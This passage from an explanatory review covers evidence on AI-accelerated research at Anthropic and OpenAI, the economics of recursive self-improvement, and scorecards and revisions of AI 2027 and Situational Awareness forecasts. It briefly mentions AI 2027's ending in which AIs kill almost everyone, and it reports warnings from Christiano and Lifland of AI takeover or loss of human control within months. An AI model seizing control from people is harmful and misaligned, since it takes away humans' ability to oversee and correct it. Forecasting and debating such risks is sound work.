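Even if the 26 percent figure is right, automating that share of the work can't explain most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. In Kwa's simple timeline model, if AI completely took over 26 percent of the work, the staff would get about 1.35 times as much done (1 / (1 − 0.26)), and progress would speed up by less than that. The rest of the acceleration would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

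Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon do so. A large increase in what AI can do by itself would matter more for takeoff than the same increase in assistance, because a company can multiply AI workers much faster than it can multiply the people directing them.

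OpenAI measures its progress against a different goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An agent that completes a task therefore can't necessarily work alone, which greatly affects how many agents each researcher can supervise. If every agent needs help once a day and each request takes half an hour, one person can keep about 16 agents working in an eight-hour day, even if the company has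 enough chips to run more.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its September figures don't measure how much faster its models are improving, so they can't confirm or contradict what METR found at Anthropic.

### Two research projects that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research, the part of the job that company figures describe least well. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

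This independent evidence fits Greenblatt's view that AI's ability to carry out research has advanced further than its judgement. It also shows why AI can write a large share of the code while doing only a small share of the useful research autonomously. For example, an agent could write all the code for a paper that an expert would reject and that may contribute almost nothing to the field.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors might have judged work on their own questions more harshly than other reviewers would. Anthropic's unreleased models are also newer than the ones Kirgis and colleagues used. The result doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, because AI that needs people to choose the direction and reject bad results can still make those people much faster.

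### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether better AI could speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR published a note on the paper in July 2026. In the growth equation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down, with human labour and chips held fixed.

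A company can speed up without meeting this condition. Suppose an improvement in AI makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work. With the same people and chips, progress would slow to 87 percent of its earlier pace. If the company also hired enough people and bought enough chips to make research another 1.3 times as fast, progress would be 13 percent faster than it was originally. An outsider who saw only the faster progress couldn't tell that it depended on the new staff and chips.

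Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI had not yet met the condition. METR's later estimate doesn't overturn that judgement, because Anthropic was still adding computing power while its progress sped up. METR was confident that training computation had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one explanation for the change in pace, but this can't be used to predict what would happen if computation stopped growing.

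The technology writer Ramez Naam was also sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with an explosion already well under way. But he wrote before METR published its assessment, and the Anthropic data show how much the conclusions can change when a company's unreleased models are included.

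An AECI trend line that becomes twice as steep in October 2025 and then stays straight shows a single increase in speed. If the loop were sustaining itself, the line would keep getting steeper. METR noted evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and said it might be underestimating the acceleration if it had given this evidence too little weight.

Its account of the causes also suggests that they could have changed while the overall pace held steady. If other causes mattered most in late 2025 and AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration a year later, AI's contribution must have grown while the total stayed near a factor of 2. Once the other causes have faded, any further growth in AI's contribution would make the line steeper. One year of scores is not enough to show whether the line has begun to steepen.

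## How the forecasts have been scored and revised

METR's assessment gave forecasters an independent figure to compare with their predictions. Five days later, AI 2027 moved some of its dates earlier, by as much as three years. It is too soon to check the predicted arrival of superintelligence, but AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* also made many smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, which several people have compared with what happened.

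### Scoring a dated story

The most direct way to score AI 2027 is to check which of its events happened on time. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, did this for the predictions about mid-2025 and found events running about one month late. Such a result depends on which predictions the reviewer counts. For example, AI 2027 describes a company that trains its models to follow a written specification, which companies were already doing in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that this was an easy prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

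Lifland and Kokotajlo's own method measures how fast a quantity is growing relative to the scenario, so a pace of 1 means it is growing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Being a month late after six months corresponds to a pace of about 0.83. A small early delay can grow into a large one. At a pace of 0.65, events fall two months behind in the first six months and more than a year behind in three years.

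Neither method tests the authors' probabilities. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a chance of about 9 percent to "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. To score that forecast, somebody would have to decide what counts as "crazy". Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo would score 0.008 if nothing of the kind happened and 0.83 if it did. But a single result would be weak evidence about his judgement, because events with a 9 percent chance should happen about one time in eleven.

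### AI 2027 against 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in 2025, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The results were uneven, as three of the graded items show.

| Item | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
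| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

On SWE-bench, models made less than a fifth of the gain that AI 2027 predicted. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about this test. They expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81 percent. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half, whereas AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low.

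The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80 percent horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the publicised graph. titotal showed that this graph didn't come from the model.

Coding and research uplift had the worst grade, a pace of only 17 percent. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The AI Futures Project later thought that uplift in late 2025 was about the same as it had originally believed uplift to be in early 2025. The 17 percent therefore combines an error about the starting point with an error about the speed, and only the error about speed is needed for predicting future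 progress.

The 65 percent figure also depends on the choice to average over categories, such as compute and revenue. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them concern compute, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered less informative than measures of ability. In the scenario, takeoff begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would begin in late 2027, and at 84 percent, around May 2027.

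Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, the whole takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected companies to add chips and staff more slowly in later years, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade improved to about 75 percent by July 2026 as more data came in, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by one month to account for this. Lifland's median was still January 2030, so he evidently didn't consider a scenario's pace so far a reliable guide to its later steps.

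Some of the story's political and commercial details have been less accurate. The leading American companies were at most two months apart in late 2025, compared with three to nine months in the story. The story also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project graded a miss. The story's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the project suspected that the survey it had chosen was a poor measure. The story was more accurate about the technical gap with China. It put Chinese models about six months behind, and a comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index put them about seven months behind.

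A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about when AI research will be automated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect the same scores and a much later date if they think benchmarks reveal little about the rest of the work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize.

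### What FutureSearch looked for

FutureSearch published its own review after six months. Its forecasters had expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* reproduces part of the review. A fast takeoff requires a company to devote vast computing power to AI agents that do its research, so FutureSearch checked which companies seemed to be preparing for that and named only Anthropic. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, xAI and Meta were also concentrating on consumers, and Google DeepMind had not changed much.

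FutureSearch argued that commercial success might distract companies from the race to AGI. This argument weakened over the following year, because the same product could both earn revenue and help with AI research. Anthropic used Claude Code in its own research while selling it at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. OpenAI kept its consumer business and still announced an automated research intern in September. FutureSearch was right about which company to watch, since METR's best evidence of acceleration came from Anthropic.

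It had also predicted that Anthropic's safety policy would make the company an unlikely source of an unchecked takeoff. So far, the policy has not prevented acceleration.

### Situational Awareness after two years

*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Its author rated three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and thought the other two were too far in the future to grade. The author disclosed that Claude did much of the research and drafting.

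The predictions about model performance on tests of professional work, growth in effective compute, and investment are on track. Spending on data centres has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projection, but revenue is behind. He had imagined a company with about $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was about $60 billion.

The one clear failure on the scorecard is the prediction that openly available models would fade as leading companies kept their algorithms secret. Instead, the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind. A commenter objected that even this gap could matter a great deal in a race. The failure weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a country could gain a lasting advantage by guarding its AI companies' secrets, but has little effect on his argument that automated researchers would speed up progress.

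*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 review of the essays, found a similar split. Dubach counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true, including that models would gain from longer reasoning and that electricity would become the main constraint on growth, and eight about politics and the economy that had failed. Dubach thinks a story with dates works well for things that follow steady trends, such as computing power and investment, and badly for elections and government decisions.

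These grades mostly cover the inputs to an intelligence explosion. In mid-2026, the prediction of an automated researcher was still open, and the predicted explosion was too far off to grade. Aschenbrenner's successful predictions about chips and spending are a reason to take his date seriously, but the claim that a tenfold speed-up would follow has not yet been graded.

### The medians and their dates

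Kokotajlo and Lifland have published forecasts for several milestones, and headlines often compare dates for different milestones. In the table, AGI means TED-AI, which comes after the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | – | 2035 |
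| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to later dates, first because of corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down, and then because of early results from the new model. The AI Futures Project wrote in December that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

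In 2026 new evidence mattered more. By April, METR's tests of newer models showed that time horizons were still growing at the faster pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

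The medians do not show how unsure the forecasters were. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029 and a range that ended in 2050.

The August forecasts also assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The team admitted that it had previously been unclear about this. Its published material implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowing, while some authors had assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between earlier and later forecasts may therefore come from a change in the question.

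### Why newspapers reported a retreat

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, and its announcement opened with that difference, so journalists had some reason to treat it as a change of mind. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), by a Japanese technology editor, reported a four-year delay and attributed it to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. But slower growth in chips and staff added only about one year, while the smaller benefit the new model expected from partial automation added about two.

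Other reports got the original scenario wrong. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and that the authors were "going back on their predictions". In the scenario, April 2027 is the month after the superhuman coder arrives. The AIs kill almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030.

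In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a clarification that listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Some of the articles had implied that the authors were confident about 2027, and most had compared the old most likely year with the date the new model produced from median inputs. The team accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It changed its website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead of Lifland's.

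The newspapers were right that the forecasts had lengthened. Kokotajlo had written on X that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". If he meant AGI, his median had moved back by about two years since April 2025. Lifland's had moved back by four years. 一色 got the same number, but by comparing the wrong figures.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote that timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and lengthened in the second half of the year. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, as reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

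### From a twofold acceleration to 2027

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's twofold acceleration and AI's 80 percent share of it. The forecasts of 10 November 2026 start from that figure. Lifland and colleagues concluded that events were now five months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

A simple calculation doesn't reproduce the five-month figure. The progress multiplier in AI 2027 covers only software. If software accounts for half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so if it grows smoothly, it passes 2.4 in about September 2026. METR's estimate for October would then be roughly on schedule.

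For events to be five months ahead of the scenario, October 2026 would have to match the scenario's March 2027, when the multiplier is 4. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would imply a multiplier that high only if software accounted for less than a quarter of progress, so Lifland and colleagues must be using another conversion or another baseline. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and this uncertainty matters even more than the choice of conversion or baseline. With software's share still at 80 percent and the same conversion, events could be anywhere from eight months behind the scenario to four months ahead of it.

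The forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on the comparison with the story. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
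| Extend the growth in software uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first three methods are conservative in that they leave out any further acceleration from automation. The date in the last row gets later if the runs must also match an earlier speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this rules out many of the fastest-growing runs.

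Most of the methods rely on figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff reports may be too high, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research AI had automated. In the typical run behind the February date, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of model training.

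The team's own earlier forecast is another reason for caution. Kokotajlo's August model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November a chance of less than 4 percent. If he had fully trusted the model, he should have concluded that a speed-up that large had probably happened only if METR's findings were about 24 times as probable with it as without it. METR's evidence is probably not that strong, because its estimate has a wide range and the public can't see the report's main evidence. But Kokotajlo had never fully trusted the model, and if he thought it could easily be wrong, much weaker evidence would be enough. The team looked for the model's mistakes in its November post but reached no firm conclusion.

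Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave chances of 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

### Reactions in November 2026

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff, also expected very rapid progress very soon. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Lifland similarly warned that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

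thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though not far under. He thought shorter timelines were justified but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if no such AI had arrived by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. He also thought that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along.

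That complaint applies more to Lifland than to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder was already November 2027, so his new forecast brought the next milestone forward by about a year. Lifland's forecast moved by about three years in less than three months. But the companies' descriptions were self-reported, and Anthropic had publicly estimated its speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2, so it was reasonable to wait for outside confirmation, even if waiting made the eventual change more abrupt.

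Ajeya Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold doesn't depend on a forecast of when the remaining research jobs will be automated. Brinsa's objection to the redactions is the most useful sceptical reply, because it applies to every forecast that uses the 1.7 figure. If the redacted evidence is weaker than METR judged, all of those forecasts move later.

### Slower forecasts

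Most other forecasts made before METR's report predicted later dates. In February 2026, Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to the two-year scorecard. The scorecard also cites Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who gave about 28 percent by 2030. A 2023 survey of AI academics had medians of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for fully automating every occupation. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project took the effect of this second change in wording as a sign that most experts had not thought much about the subject.

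AI 2027's co-authors disagree. One of them, Scott Alexander, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that there is a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He describes the speed of recursive self-improvement as one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

These forecasts can't be compared directly with a date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could arrive well before an AI that does most office work. TED-AI is a closer match, but the forecasts still differ widely. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while Metaculus had given AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029. Part of the gap is due to when the forecasts were made. The Metaculus users, Samotsvety and the academics had not seen METR's report, so their forecasts are evidence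 of what people expected before it came out, not a rejection of the November argument.

### Responsive or poorly anchored

Frequent revision is a fault only if the changes don't follow from good evidence. Kokotajlo responded to evidence as a forecaster should, having written down in December 2025 what would change his mind. He thought AI progress would probably slow over the next year or two, but said he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept up their pace or revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He also wanted to rebuild the model around coding uplift once there was enough data. By April 2026 the trends had not slowed and he shortened his forecast, and in August the team made uplift its main method.

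Other changes are harder to defend. Kokotajlo used Claude Opus 4.6's results to shorten the doubling time, then lowered the time horizon he required because the model was impressive, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice. A forecaster who expects to revise an estimate in a particular direction should usually do so at once. In December, Kokotajlo had private information that made him expect to shorten his timelines within months, but he left his median unchanged.

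Lifland's dates drifted similarly. His AGI median moved later twice in a row during 2025, and his forecasts then moved earlier three times in 2026. These changes are too few to prove that he was reacting too slowly, but slow reactions would produce runs in one direction like these.

A few uncertain inputs can move the forecast date by years. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's explanation of why an influential 2020 forecast by Cotra went wrong. Her median date for AI as important as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. She predicted computing costs and spending quite well, but this was outweighed by her assumption that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over ten years, the first rate makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times.

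The November forecast depends just as heavily on the speed-up of 1.7. The revisions therefore show that the team responds to evidence, but also that the evidence leaves the date very uncertain. A change of three years is small compared with Lifland's August range for the automated coder, which covered more than four decades, but it is large for anyone who has to plan around the median.

By the end of 2027, people should be able to score the claim that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year. They may disagree about the score, because the claim assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models. If companies slow down and the AI researcher doesn't arrive, the forecasters can fairly reply that their condition wasn't met. They could prevent much of that dispute by stating in advance how long and how widespread a pause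 must be to count as a substantial slowdown.
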